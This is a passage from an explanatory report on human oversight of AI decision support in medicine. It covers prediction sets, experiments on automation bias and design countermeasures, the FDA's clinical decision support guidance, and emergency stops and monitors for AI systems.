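To see why this gives 90% coverage, imagine adding the score of the new patient's true diagnosis to the 99 calibration scores. Nobody knows that score yet. But if the patient comes from the same population as the calibration cases, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, and whenever it is, it can't exceed the threshold and the true diagnosis is in the set. In general:

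P(true diagnosis is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The argument holds even for a poor classifier, which gives the same coverage as a good one but usually needs larger sets.

Guaranteeing higher coverage requires more calibration cases. With fewer than 99, the only way to guarantee 99% coverage is to include every possible diagnosis in the set.

### What 90% coverage does not promise

The 90% in the example is an average over many patients and many possible sets of calibration cases, so this patient's chance of having one of the three listed diagnoses may be higher or lower. Hullman and colleagues note that even researchers sometimes misdescribe prediction sets like this one as "personalized" measures of uncertainty.

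The average can hide large differences between patients. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have common conditions, and their sets contain the true diagnosis 95% of the time. The other 100 have rare conditions, and their sets contain it only 45% of the time. Overall, the sets contain the true diagnosis for 855 + 45 = 900 patients, which meets the promised 90%, but 55% of patients with rare conditions get a set that omits it.

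Designers can calibrate separately for each group of patients, but this takes more data, and small groups have the least. No method can guarantee coverage for each individual without assumptions about how the data arise.

The hospital's long-run coverage also depends on which calibration cases it happens to draw. With 99 cases, coverage could easily be 87% or 93% instead of 90%. Halving the typical error takes about four times as many cases. The guarantee no longer holds if new patients differ from the calibration cases, for instance because the hospital buys a different scanner or a new disease appears.

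Perfect coverage alone doesn't make a set useful, because a set of every known disease would always include the right one without helping the doctor make a diagnosis. Hullman and colleagues mainly object that a set doesn't show how likely each item is, so the doctor has to find her own way of choosing between them.

A set built this way also treats all omissions as equally serious. In the example, the threshold excludes a collapsed lung at 5%, although the condition can be fatal and a chest X-ray can usually detect it. A doctor who saw a reliable 5% would probably order the X-ray. With reliable probabilities, she could weigh each diagnosis by the harm of missing it, but she can't do that from a list alone. Hullman and colleagues cite work showing that prediction sets are ideal for people who want the best possible outcome in the worst case. That may suit some medical decisions, but a doctor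 who always planned for the worst case would order far too many tests.

One practical reason to present a set of answers is that reliable probabilities are hard to obtain when there are many possible answers. Conformal prediction can produce these sets with any existing classifier and needs only a modest number of extra cases.

However, conformal prediction needs a true answer to calibrate against. A breathless patient has some condition, whether or not anyone finds it, but early prostate cancer has no single correct treatment. A designer could calibrate on the treatments that doctors chose in the past, but then the set of options would be built to contain the usual choice. The method is therefore of little use for the decisions where a list of options matters most for patients' autonomy.

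### Experiments with lists

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether people benefit from the varying length of prediction sets. They recruited people online for three everyday tasks: naming objects photographed from awkward angles, identifying the emotion in online comments, and classifying names in sentences (as a person or a place, for example). They randomly assigned each participant to receive no help, a list of the AI's top three answers, or a prediction set. Participants with either kind of list saw how often such lists contain the right answer, but not any ranking or probabilities.

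| Task | Possible answers | AI's top answer right | Top three contain right answer | Prediction set contains right answer | Average length of set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions | 10 | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Names | 10 | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

In the emotion task, the AI's top answer was wrong almost a third of the time, but the right answer was missing from its top three in fewer than 6% of cases.

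In all three tasks, people with prediction sets were significantly more accurate than people with fixed lists of three. The sets contained the right answer slightly less often than the lists, so coverage can't explain the advantage. Cresswell and colleagues conclude that people use a set's length to judge how uncertain the AI is.

A simpler explanation for at least part of the result is that shorter lists leave fewer wrong answers to choose from. In the object task, picking at random from the top three would give the right answer about 32% of the time, compared with more than half the time for picking at random from the prediction sets, even if the person ignored what a set's length meant.

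More importantly, the experiment shows that lists of varying length are better than lists of fixed length, but it doesn't test whether either is better than a single recommendation, because no group saw one. Babbar and colleagues made that comparison in 2022, but Cresswell and colleagues point out that Babbar's team hand-picked images to highlight cases where the AI's top answer was wrong or the lists were short, which favoured the lists. There is therefore little direct evidence for the main argument for lists.

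Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez studied a stricter design, in which people must choose from the prediction set. Their group first tested it in 2023 with simulated experts. In a later study, human participants did better when they had to choose from the set than when they could also choose other answers.

Whether this restriction helps depends on how people use their freedom. Let *C* be the coverage, *s* the share of cases that people get right when the answer is in the set and they must choose from it, and *u* the same share when they may go outside it. Let *v* be the share they get right on their own when the set leaves the answer out. The restriction raises accuracy if:

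C × (s − u) > (1 − C) × v

Suppose coverage is 90%, meaning the set contains the right answer in 90% of cases, and people who can choose freely get 30% of the remaining cases right. Restricting people to the set then loses 30 right answers in every 1,000 cases. To improve overall accuracy, the restriction has to prevent more than 30 mistakes in the other 900 cases, where people with a free choice sometimes reject a set that contains the right answer.

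An expert who often knows better than the AI would lose more than a novice from being restricted to the AI's set of options. The restriction would also be hard to defend in a hospital, even if it raised average accuracy, because a doctor who was sure of a diagnosis outside the set could not record it. She would therefore lack the authority that an effectively final decision requires. For high-risk systems, the restriction would conflict with the AI Act's requirement that people be able to override the output.

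### Advice from several AIs

People can also get several options by asking several AI systems. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied how the number of advisers and the agreement between them affect decisions. In the main experiment, 260 people in Japan made 50 predictions each. Depending on the task, they predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. They made a first prediction, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and made a final prediction. Every AI was right in exactly 70% of cases.

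Three advisers were somewhat better than one. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% in the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% in the dating task. Accuracy in the reoffending task did not differ significantly. Five advisers did not improve accuracy further.

People relied on the advice more when the advisers agreed, but having more advisers did not consistently increase reliance. The table gives the results for people with three advisers, counting the majority view as the advice. Relative AI reliance measures how often people corrected a wrong first answer when the advice was right, and relative self-reliance measures how often they kept a right first answer when the advice was wrong.

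| Task | Corrected, all three agree | Corrected, two against one | Kept, all three agree | Kept, two against one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

People found unanimous advice harder to resist, whether it was right or wrong. One participant wrote that when the AIs formed a majority, "I felt I had to go along". In the income task, people with three advisers also felt less in charge of their decisions (3.14 out of 6) than people with one (3.87). The rating was 4.21 with five advisers, so the number of advisers alone doesn't explain the difference.

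Giving more weight to unanimous advice can be reasonable. If three AIs were each right 70% of the time and made their mistakes independently, all three would be right in 34.3% of cases and all wrong in 2.7%, so unanimous advice would be right about 93% of the time. But the AIs in this experiment had all learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many mistakes. The same problem can arise when someone asks three chatbots the same question, because the chatbots may have learned from much the same text.

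The experiment is also relevant to presenting several options, because each question had only two possible answers. People saw a case for both answers when the AIs disagreed, but for only one when they agreed. Participants were much better at keeping a right answer when they saw both sides, but much worse at correcting a wrong one. When their first answer differed from the advice, their final accuracy was only slightly higher with unanimous advice than with divided advice in the income task (57% against 51%), and the difference was not significant in the other two tasks.

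Showing both options therefore seems to have replaced some over-reliance with under-reliance, without making people much better at telling good advice from bad. The comparison is imperfect because the AIs probably disagreed more on hard cases. With five AIs split three to two, the advice did not significantly improve accuracy, and some participants said that disagreement confused them.

### The FDA's rule on lists

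American regulators used the idea of a list to decide which software they would oversee. Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, some clinical decision support does not count as a medical device, so its makers don't need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. The software has to meet four criteria:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces.
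- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for those recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

FDA's guidance on these criteria, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), held that software failed the third criterion if it gave a specific diagnosis or treatment, because that was a directive. Software that gave a list of options could pass, even if it ranked them. Software that picked one cancer drug for a patient was therefore a device, while software that ranked several approved drugs could be exempt.

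The FDA's reason was automation bias. It argued that people are more likely to accept what software suggests without considering other information when it gives a single output instead of a list. The only source it cited for this was a 2004 conference paper on systems for time-critical decisions, although the guidance already excluded software for urgent decisions from the exemption.

Listing several options did not by itself exempt software from FDA regulation as a device. Software that ranked possible diagnoses for a radiologist was still a device because it analysed a scan.

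Critics attacked the reasoning as well as the practical effects. The law firm Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022) argued that Congress can't have meant automation bias to disqualify software, because all decision support involves automation. It also warned that adding unlikely options could do more harm than good when one answer is by far the most likely. The Federation of American Hospitals (FAH, 2020) had objected to an earlier draft on broader grounds, arguing that anything the software produces is only a recommendation, however strong, as long as a human makes the actual decision.

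The hospitals' argument holds for decisions that are formally final, but the FDA was concerned with whether they are final in practice. Cigna's doctors formally made the decision in every batch they signed, but the software's influence on them was more than a suggestion.

The FDA relaxed its position in January 2026. Under its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software may give a single recommendation without being subject to the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. One example is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Another lists several possible diagnoses, or only one if the alternatives are "highly improbable".

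The legal change is smaller than the practical one. At the FDA's public briefing in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials explained that a single recommendation still fails the third criterion but that the agency does not intend to enforce the rules against it. Gonzalez and Newberger point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the FDA can therefore withdraw its leniency later. They also note that the guidance no longer contains the sentence contrasting a single output with a list of options.

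Supporters say the old rule did not fit medical practice. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the rule seemed to require a list of options in every situation, even when guidelines supported only one treatment. In those cases, a developer had to choose between following good practice and qualifying for the exemption.

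Opponents worry about who decides that only one option is appropriate. The FDA doesn't define "appropriate", and *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026), an essay on the doctors' website KevinMD, warns that commercial pressure may lead developers to interpret the word generously. The essay adds that doctors remain liable for their decisions, but "influence is harder to regulate than responsibility". Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety.

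The opponents have the better argument on this point. Ruling out alternatives is a large part of making a diagnosis, and under the new policy the software may do this before the doctor sees anything. A doctor who gets one recommendation can't tell from the recommendation alone whether the other options were inappropriate or the software overlooked them. The policy would be easier to defend if developers had to show how often their single recommendations are right. A prediction set with only one diagnosis could be a starting point, but coverage is averaged over sets of all sizes, so developers would have to check the single-diagnosis sets separately.

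The FDA has since considered other ways of sorting software. In October 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) responded to an FDA discussion paper on assessing generative AI devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. The Chamber, a business federation, supports the approach but wants it refined. Independence and potential harm seem to matter more than the number of options on the screen, since a list of three chemotherapy drugs can do far more harm than a single recommendation for a hay fever tablet.

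### When a list doesn't help

A list with 90% coverage leaves out the right diagnosis for one patient in ten on average, and a doctor who has carefully compared three wrong diagnoses may feel she has checked the case. She is better protected if she writes down her own candidates before she sees the list, as in a sequential workflow. An entry for "none of these" would also remind her that the list can be incomplete. Sometimes no diagnosis passes the threshold, so the list is empty and the system in effect gives no advice.

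Padding causes the opposite problem. If software adds two far-fetched diagnoses to one serious candidate, the doctor still has only one real option, and she may order tests to rule out the others. In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) ask whether AI should suggest long lists of diagnoses or only the most likely ones until doctors have ruled those out. A list that is too short may miss a patient's condition, but one that is too long can bury the important details and lead to unnecessary tests. Prediction sets partly avoid padding because they are short when the classifier is confident.

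Ranking a list of options can lead people to treat the top one as the only answer. The FDA accepted ranked lists in 2022, although its concern about automation bias also applies to the top item. In Cusacovich and colleagues' trial, the AI assistant displayed several possible diagnoses. Doctors who saw a wrong main suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis at least as often as doctors who couldn't see it, so there is no sign that showing the other diagnoses helped them avoid the error.

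Removing the ranking isn't clearly better, because a doctor has good reason to want to know that one diagnosis is more than twice as likely as another. Software could instead list the most dangerous diagnoses first, which would show her what to rule out without suggesting which diagnosis is correct.

Lists also take time to read. In Cresswell and colleagues' experiment, people were not always faster with a list than with no help. A driver about to hit a stopped lorry can't compare three manoeuvres, and a doctor treating a patient in shock may not have time to compare three drugs. The 2026 guidance keeps software for urgent decisions under the device rules, even if it offers a list. A tool that predicts heart attacks and strokes over the coming years may be exempt, but one that predicts them over the next 24 hours is not, because the doctor would have too little time to examine the basis for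 its prediction.

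## Other designs that make a person judge before accepting

A list of possible answers makes a doctor compare them, but the software often has only one. Designers can still change when she sees that answer, what she knows about its reliability, or whether she sees it at all.

Such a design should reduce acceptance of wrong advice without reducing acceptance of right advice. Suppose software assesses 1,000 scans and gets 900 right. The only possible answers are "tumour" and "no tumour", so a radiologist who rejects a suggestion is right only if the suggestion was wrong. The table compares a design that makes her distrust all suggestions with one that makes her distrust only the wrong ones.

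| | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right decisions in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special design | 95% | 60% | 895 |
| General distrust | 85% | 50% | 815 |
| Selective distrust | 95% | 50% | 905 |

General distrust makes her over-rely less, but she also makes 80 more mistakes. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *w* the fall in acceptance of wrong advice and *r* the fall in acceptance of right advice. The design raises accuracy only if:

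(1 − a) × w > a × r

*w* has to be more than nine times *r* if the AI is right 90% of the time, and more than 49 times *r* if it is right 98% of the time.

### Recording an answer first

In an answer-first design, the person must record an answer before seeing the AI's. If the two answers differ, the person knows where to look again. The intensive-care doctors who stopped most of the unsafe doses had chosen their own doses first. But no group in that simulation saw the advice first, so we can't tell how much the order helped.

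The order may matter more when the AI gives an explanation. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes an experiment on diagnosing skin disease, published in August 2026. Participants relied on the AI more when they saw its explanation before forming their own view.

Recording an answer before seeing the AI's only partly protects people from wrong advice. When the AI was wrong in Chanda and colleagues' experiment with skin questions, physicians who started with the right answer still gave it up about a third of the time (17 of 48 cases). Those who started with a wrong answer never corrected it, so the design can help only people whose first answer is right.

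The design could also make people keep their wrong answers, as some of these physicians did when the AI was right. But they all answered first, so the experiment can't show whether committing to an answer made them less willing to change it.

The main drawback is time. A doctor has to work through each case without help before considering the AI's answer, so the AI can't save her the first reading.

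### Delays and advice on request

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested answer-first designs alongside one that made people wait for the AI's answer and one that showed it only if they asked. All three use cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick, habitual response so that the person thinks the problem through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

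Buçinca and colleagues found that these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But people tended to dislike the designs that worked best, finding them frustrating or cumbersome.

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots that reviews this research, cites a later study with less encouraging results. In it, 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. All three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

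Neither a delay nor a request button shows which advice is wrong. A delay helps people reject bad advice without also rejecting good advice only if they can recognise bad advice when given time to consider it. People who don't request advice avoid the AI's mistakes but also miss its right answers.

Delays also add up. A 30-second wait on each of 100 scans takes 50 minutes, most of it spent on scans the AI has read correctly.

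### Warnings about error

A warning is easy to add, since it can be one sentence on a screen. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments about an invented disease. People had to decide whether tissue samples contained more dark or light cells, which was easy without help. An AI suggested a diagnosis for each of 60 samples and was wrong about 10 of them, all with the same 60–40 split between the two colours.

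In the first experiment, some of the 175 students were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were right, and the rest nothing about its accuracy. When the AI was wrong, the three groups made errors on 13%, 20% and 29% of samples, respectively. The first two groups received equivalent information, but only the group told about errors did significantly better than the uninformed group, and only in the later samples.

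The other two experiments used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. In the second, the warning reduced errors on these samples from about 30% to 17%. In the third, it made no significant difference (32% with the warning and 35% without). People who did the third experiment without AI got only 4% of the same samples wrong.

The warnings hardly affected results when the AI was right, which suggests that they did not cause general distrust. However, most of those samples were so easy that nobody needed the advice. People without AI misjudged one harder type of sample in the third experiment 13% of the time. With correct advice, the error rate was 5% for people who had read the warning and 3% for those who had not, so people who had read the warning still got most of the benefit.

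A lack of awareness doesn't explain the remaining errors well. In the third experiment, 81% of people who received no warning still said they had noticed the AI making mistakes.

### Signals about a particular answer

A general warning leaves people to work out which advice to doubt. Qazi and colleagues, who had earlier shown that wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI, tried to solve this with behavioural nudges, small cues that steer attention without restricting choices.

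*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians trained in AI six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical questions and a traffic-light cue for each recommendation.

The trial's registration explains how the traffic light works. Three language models rate their confidence in the recommendation, and their average determines the colour:

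- Red means that the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange means that it is above that but below 100%.
- Green means that all three models are completely confident.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is promising, but the score averages cases with right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show whether the physicians became more selective. Because the advice was wrong in half the cases, the average would rise if the cues helped more with wrong advice than they hurt with right advice. In a clinic where 2% of recommendations were wrong, the average benefit per wrong recommendation would have to be more than 49 times the average harm per right one.

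The traffic light also depends on the other models detecting the error. They may detect planted errors more easily than errors they would make themselves, and one of the three raters was GPT-5.1, the model that produced the recommendations. An error that all three models shared could get a green light, which might make a physician less careful than having no light. The design mostly requires extra computing, because three models have to assess every recommendation.

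### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

An AI that abstains when it is unsure can prevent some over-reliance, because the person has to decide those cases without its advice. Abstaining may also change how people treat the advice it does give.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied this second effect with 455 people who made eight decisions about personal finance. Participants chose an option, usually saw the AI's advice, and could then change their choice. The AI advised one group on every decision, but showed the other group "No advice available" on two of the middle four. The researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions.

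| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two kinds of user was statistically significant, but the fall among people with lower self-ratings was not significant by itself. How skilled people thought they were predicted how they responded to abstention, but their actual accuracy did not.

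Abstention seems to have done more to keep the self-rated experts receptive to advice than to make them more receptive. When their first answer was wrong, the share who took the AI's advice fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the session if the AI always advised, but rose slightly if it sometimes abstained. Wolczynski and colleagues think judging every recommendation tires experts. The experts reported less mental effort when the AI abstained, but in the researchers' analysis the reduced effort accounted for only about 2 points of the increase in acceptance.

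All the advice in this experiment was right, so it can't show whether people would also accept more wrong advice. The AI also abstained at random rather than on its least certain cases. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and abstaining on the least certain cases removes 84 of them. If users accepted 38% of wrong advice without abstention and 53% with it, the number of errors they accepted would still fall from 38 to about 8. Abstention could therefore reduce harm even if it made people less critical, as long as the AI's uncertainty estimates identify the cases where it is likely to be wrong.

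### Why explanations often fail

Showing the AI's reasoning can make a wrong answer more convincing, even when the aim is to help people judge it.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people whether cars were worth more than $15,000 or less. An AI gave advice that was right half the time, and about half the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced its answer. People who found the AI more transparent were more likely to switch from their own answer to the AI's, both when this corrected a mistake and when it introduced one. The two effects were almost equal (0.174 and 0.173).

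The effect on wrong advice combines one helpful influence with two harmful ones:

−0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217 = 0.173

The first number is the direct link between transparency and following wrong advice. It is negative, as designers would hope. But people who found the AI transparent also thought it more competent (0.211) and held it more responsible for the result (0.217), and both beliefs were associated with following more wrong advice.

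These figures concern people's impressions of transparency, reported after the task, so having followed the AI may have made it seem clearer. Being shown an explanation was only weakly correlated with following wrong advice (0.11), so the study is better evidence of how explanations can backfire than of how often they do.

The skin disease experiment compared explanations with answers alone more directly. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that wrong advice lowered lay people's accuracy by 14.6% when they saw only the AI's answer and by 21.1% when a language model explained it. When the AI was right, explanations helped them more than answers alone did. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

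Primary care physicians were better at resisting wrong explanations. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and 25.8% with the answer alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Explanations did make their confidence a better guide to whether they were right, which could help them decide when to ask a colleague.

Some explanations improve accuracy without helping people catch errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation.

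Spitzer and colleagues' data give little support for their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's mistakes. When both the diagnosis and any explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the AI in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the brief answer. The AI was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%), so part of the gain may have come from better advice.

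### When explanations make checking easier

Explanations help when checking the answer with them takes less effort than solving the problem without the AI. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only under this condition. For example, finding the way out of a maze can take minutes, but anyone can see in seconds whether a line drawn by the software crosses a wall.

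The earlier condition for a worthwhile check, *p × d × L > c*, helps explain the difference. A useful explanation lowers *c*, the effort of checking. If it cuts a check from five minutes to 30 seconds, checking becomes worthwhile for errors a tenth as harmful as before. A persuasive explanation may leave *c* unchanged but make the person think that *p*, the chance of an error, is lower, so they check less.

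A chatbot that summarises a patient's history could link each statement to the line in the record that supports it, so that a doctor can check a claimed allergy in seconds. A paragraph explaining why the patient probably has lupus doesn't save her much work, because she still has to judge whether the symptoms fit. Links also don't make it easy to notice what the summary leaves out.

Breaking a long task into steps can also make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* describes a data-analysis tool that showed users its subgoals and assumptions and let them edit these, which helped them verify and correct the results.

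### Do the designs affect wrong advice only?

Few of these experiments measured the effects on right and wrong advice separately.

| Design | Acceptance of wrong advice | Acceptance of right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | May fall, if the first answer is right | May also fall |
| Delay or advice on request | Fell in early tests, but not in psychiatric cases | Unclear |
| Warning | Fell in two of three experiments | Hardly changed |
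| Accuracy figure and traffic light | Not reported separately | Not reported separately |
| Abstention | Not tested | Rose among self-rated experts |
| Explanation for lay people | Rose | Rose |
| Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists | About the same as with a brief answer | Probably rose |

Warnings have the best direct evidence of a selective effect, but that evidence comes from an easy task, and the effect did not hold up in the third experiment. Traffic lights and explanations that are easy to check are in principle more likely to be selective, because they give people information about the particular answer. A delay or a general warning is the same for every answer, so people have to find the bad ones themselves.

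### Effects over time

None of these experiments tested the designs in routine use. The warning, abstention and car-price experiments each took about 15 minutes, and the nudge trial was a single session of about 75 minutes. Some hospitals use sequential reading every day, but we can't tell from that whether doctors are still recording careful first answers after a year.

People may well adapt to these designs. A doctor who has to enter a diagnosis before seeing the AI's could start typing the first thing that comes to mind. Someone facing a 30-second delay could use it to answer email. The Tesla drivers in the IIHS study similarly learned to stop the attention warnings without necessarily watching the road.

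Even within Vicente and Matute's short third experiment, people followed more of the AI's wrong advice in the second half of the assisted phase than in the first, whether or not they had read the warning. A hospital that adopts one of these designs could test for such changes by planting known errors among practice cases at the start, after a month and after a year. It would also need to count how often staff reject right advice, because a design that merely made them distrust the AI would also lead them to catch more errors.

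## What an emergency stop is, and what it means in medicine

A doctor who rejects a wrong suggestion protects one patient, but faulty software may make the same mistake with the next. Sometimes the right response is to stop the system. An emergency stop halts a system to prevent imminent harm, and the system stays stopped until someone deliberately restarts it. The table compares an emergency stop with four other interventions, using an insulin pump as the example.

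| Intervention | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Replaces one output with a person's own decision | The user changes a suggested dose |
| Veto | Blocks one action before it begins | The user cancels a dose that the pump has announced |
| Pause | Suspends operation for a while, with a plan to resume | The user suspends delivery while changing the tubing |
| Emergency stop | Ends operation at once because harm is imminent | The user halts the pump during a large overdose |
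| Withdrawal from service | Takes the system out of use, often for good | The manufacturer tells everyone to stop using the pump |

An emergency stop has to work within seconds for whoever notices the danger, while a withdrawal can take days but has to reach every user. MiniMed's *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE CORRECTION* (2026) told people with certain Flex insulin pumps to stop using them and go back to their back-up plan, because the pumps had not been fully tested. By 20 August, MiniMed knew of three pumps that had failed to turn on at first use, and of no injuries. This was a withdrawal rather than an emergency stop because nobody was in immediate danger.

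### Emergency stops on machines

Factory engineers worked out the requirements for an emergency stop long before anyone needed one for AI. The international standard ISO 13850, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), includes these:

- A single human action triggers the stop.
- The stop is available at all times and overrides the machine's other functions, without impairing protective ones such as the release of trapped people.
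- The machine stays stopped until someone resets it by hand. The reset allows a restart but doesn't cause one.
- Stopping creates no additional hazards.
- Nobody has to think about the consequences before pressing the button.
- The stop supplements other safeguards and never replaces them, so a manufacturer can't leave a blade unguarded because there is a button nearby.

The rule about consequences is the hardest to meet outside a factory. Someone who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a machine has no time to weigh options, so the designer must make sure in advance that pressing the button is the right choice. The standard doesn't apply to machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. It also allows a button to stop only part of an installation if stopping everything would create new hazards.

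Under ISO's definition, only a person can trigger an emergency stop, and an automatic shutdown is a separate safety function. For AI systems, it makes sense for the definition to include stops triggered by a program, because a fault can develop when nobody is watching or faster than anyone can react.

Another standard, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three ways of stopping a machine, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for users of its robots:

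- Category 0 cuts the power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop but leaves the power on.

wenglor's *Stop Category*, a sensor maker's guide, explains that categories 0 and 1 are suitable for shutdown in an emergency but category 2 is not. Cutting the power at once may sound safest, but Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* describes category 0 as an uncontrolled stop. Some parts of a machine may need power to remain safe. ISO gives the example of a magnetic chuck, which holds a workpiece in place and could release it if the current failed.

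### A halt "in a safe state"

The EU's AI Act applies the same idea to high-risk AI. Article 14(4)(e) of the European Commission's consolidated text requires that the people who oversee a system be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure. The system must then "come to a halt in a safe state". Providers have to make this possible only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

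A safe state is a condition in which the stopped system does acceptably little harm. Article 14 doesn't define the term, so the provider has to work out what it means for each product. The article is also much less specific than ISO 13850. For example, it doesn't require the stop to be available at all times or forbid a reset from restarting the system. It also doesn't specify when someone should use the stop, although Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed.

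A machine that has stopped moving is usually safe. Software that marks suspicious regions on mammograms is safe after a stop only if the radiologist knows it has stopped. Otherwise she may think an unmarked scan means the software found nothing. A stopped insulin pump does not stay safe for long, because its user still needs insulin. How safe it is to stop the pump depends on the fallback, such as a supply of insulin pens.

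### Who or what triggers the stop

A stop button is useless unless a monitor detects the danger. The monitor can be a person or a separate program that watches for signs that the system should stop.

People can notice problems nobody anticipated, but as Bainbridge observed, they are bad at watching for rare events. Some medical devices also act too fast for anyone to intervene, according to the RAPS handbook chapter, so a program has to trigger their emergency stop.

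For diagnostic software, the human monitor may be a committee. In *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues recommend that hospitals set up a governance committee of people who understand both the AI system and its clinical use, to monitor the system together with its developers.

*AEGIS* describes a program that monitors medical AI. In one test, the program repeatedly assessed a model that predicts sepsis, using a fixed set of 4,067 patients. It was set to reject any version of the model that detected fewer than 65% of sepsis cases, and to call for clinical review if detection fell below 66% or if the model correctly cleared fewer than 60% of patients without sepsis. A separate alarm responded to large changes in the data. The test showed how such rules operate, but it did not show that the model was fit for patients.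 The detection thresholds for review and rejection are also only one percentage point apart, so chance could move a model from one to the other. If 300 of the patients had sepsis, one point would be three patients.

A monitor should not depend on the parts it is checking. If a glucose sensor reads too high, a program that checks insulin doses against the same sensor will approve an overdose. A monitor's warnings also have to reach someone. AONL (2025), an American organisation of nursing leaders, reports that the FDA received accounts of diabetes device users not getting or not hearing smartphone alerts they thought they had set up correctly. Some of these missed alerts may have contributed to serious harm, including deaths.

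### When to stop

Stopping is justified when the harm to be expected from continuing is greater than the harm of stopping:

p × L > S

Here p is the probability that continuing will cause harm, L is the size of that harm and S is the harm of stopping. Dividing by L gives the probability at which to stop:

p > S ÷ L

Suppose the mammogram software might be faulty. A missed cancer counts as 1,000 units of harm, and switching the software off for an afternoon counts as 2, because it slows the radiologists down. They should stop using it if the chance of a missed cancer is above 0.2%. Because this threshold is so low, a reasonable suspicion of a fault is enough to justify switching the software off.

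Suppose an insulin pump may be about to give its sleeping user an overdose, which also counts as 1,000 units of harm. Stopping the pump would leave her without insulin until morning, which counts as 200. The pump should then stop only if the chance of an overdose is above 20%.

If the pump can wake her and she keeps an insulin pen by the bed, the harm of stopping might fall to 10 units and the threshold to 1%. A better fallback makes it reasonable to stop much sooner, even if the pump and its monitor are no better.

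These numbers are invented, and in a real emergency nobody knows p exactly. ISO's rule is that the person pressing the button should not have to weigh the consequences, so the designer has to do this calculation beforehand. For the mammogram software, the designer can tell staff to switch it off whenever they are in doubt. For the pump, the best choice depends on the time of day and on what supplies the user keeps by the bed.

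### Why most stops can be false alarms

Even an accurate monitor will cause mostly unnecessary stops if dangerous faults are rare. Suppose a system develops one dangerous fault in 10,000 hours. Its monitor detects 99% of these faults and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the hours without one. In 10,000 hours, it will cause about 0.99 justified stops and 10 unnecessary ones:

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 10) ≈ 0.09

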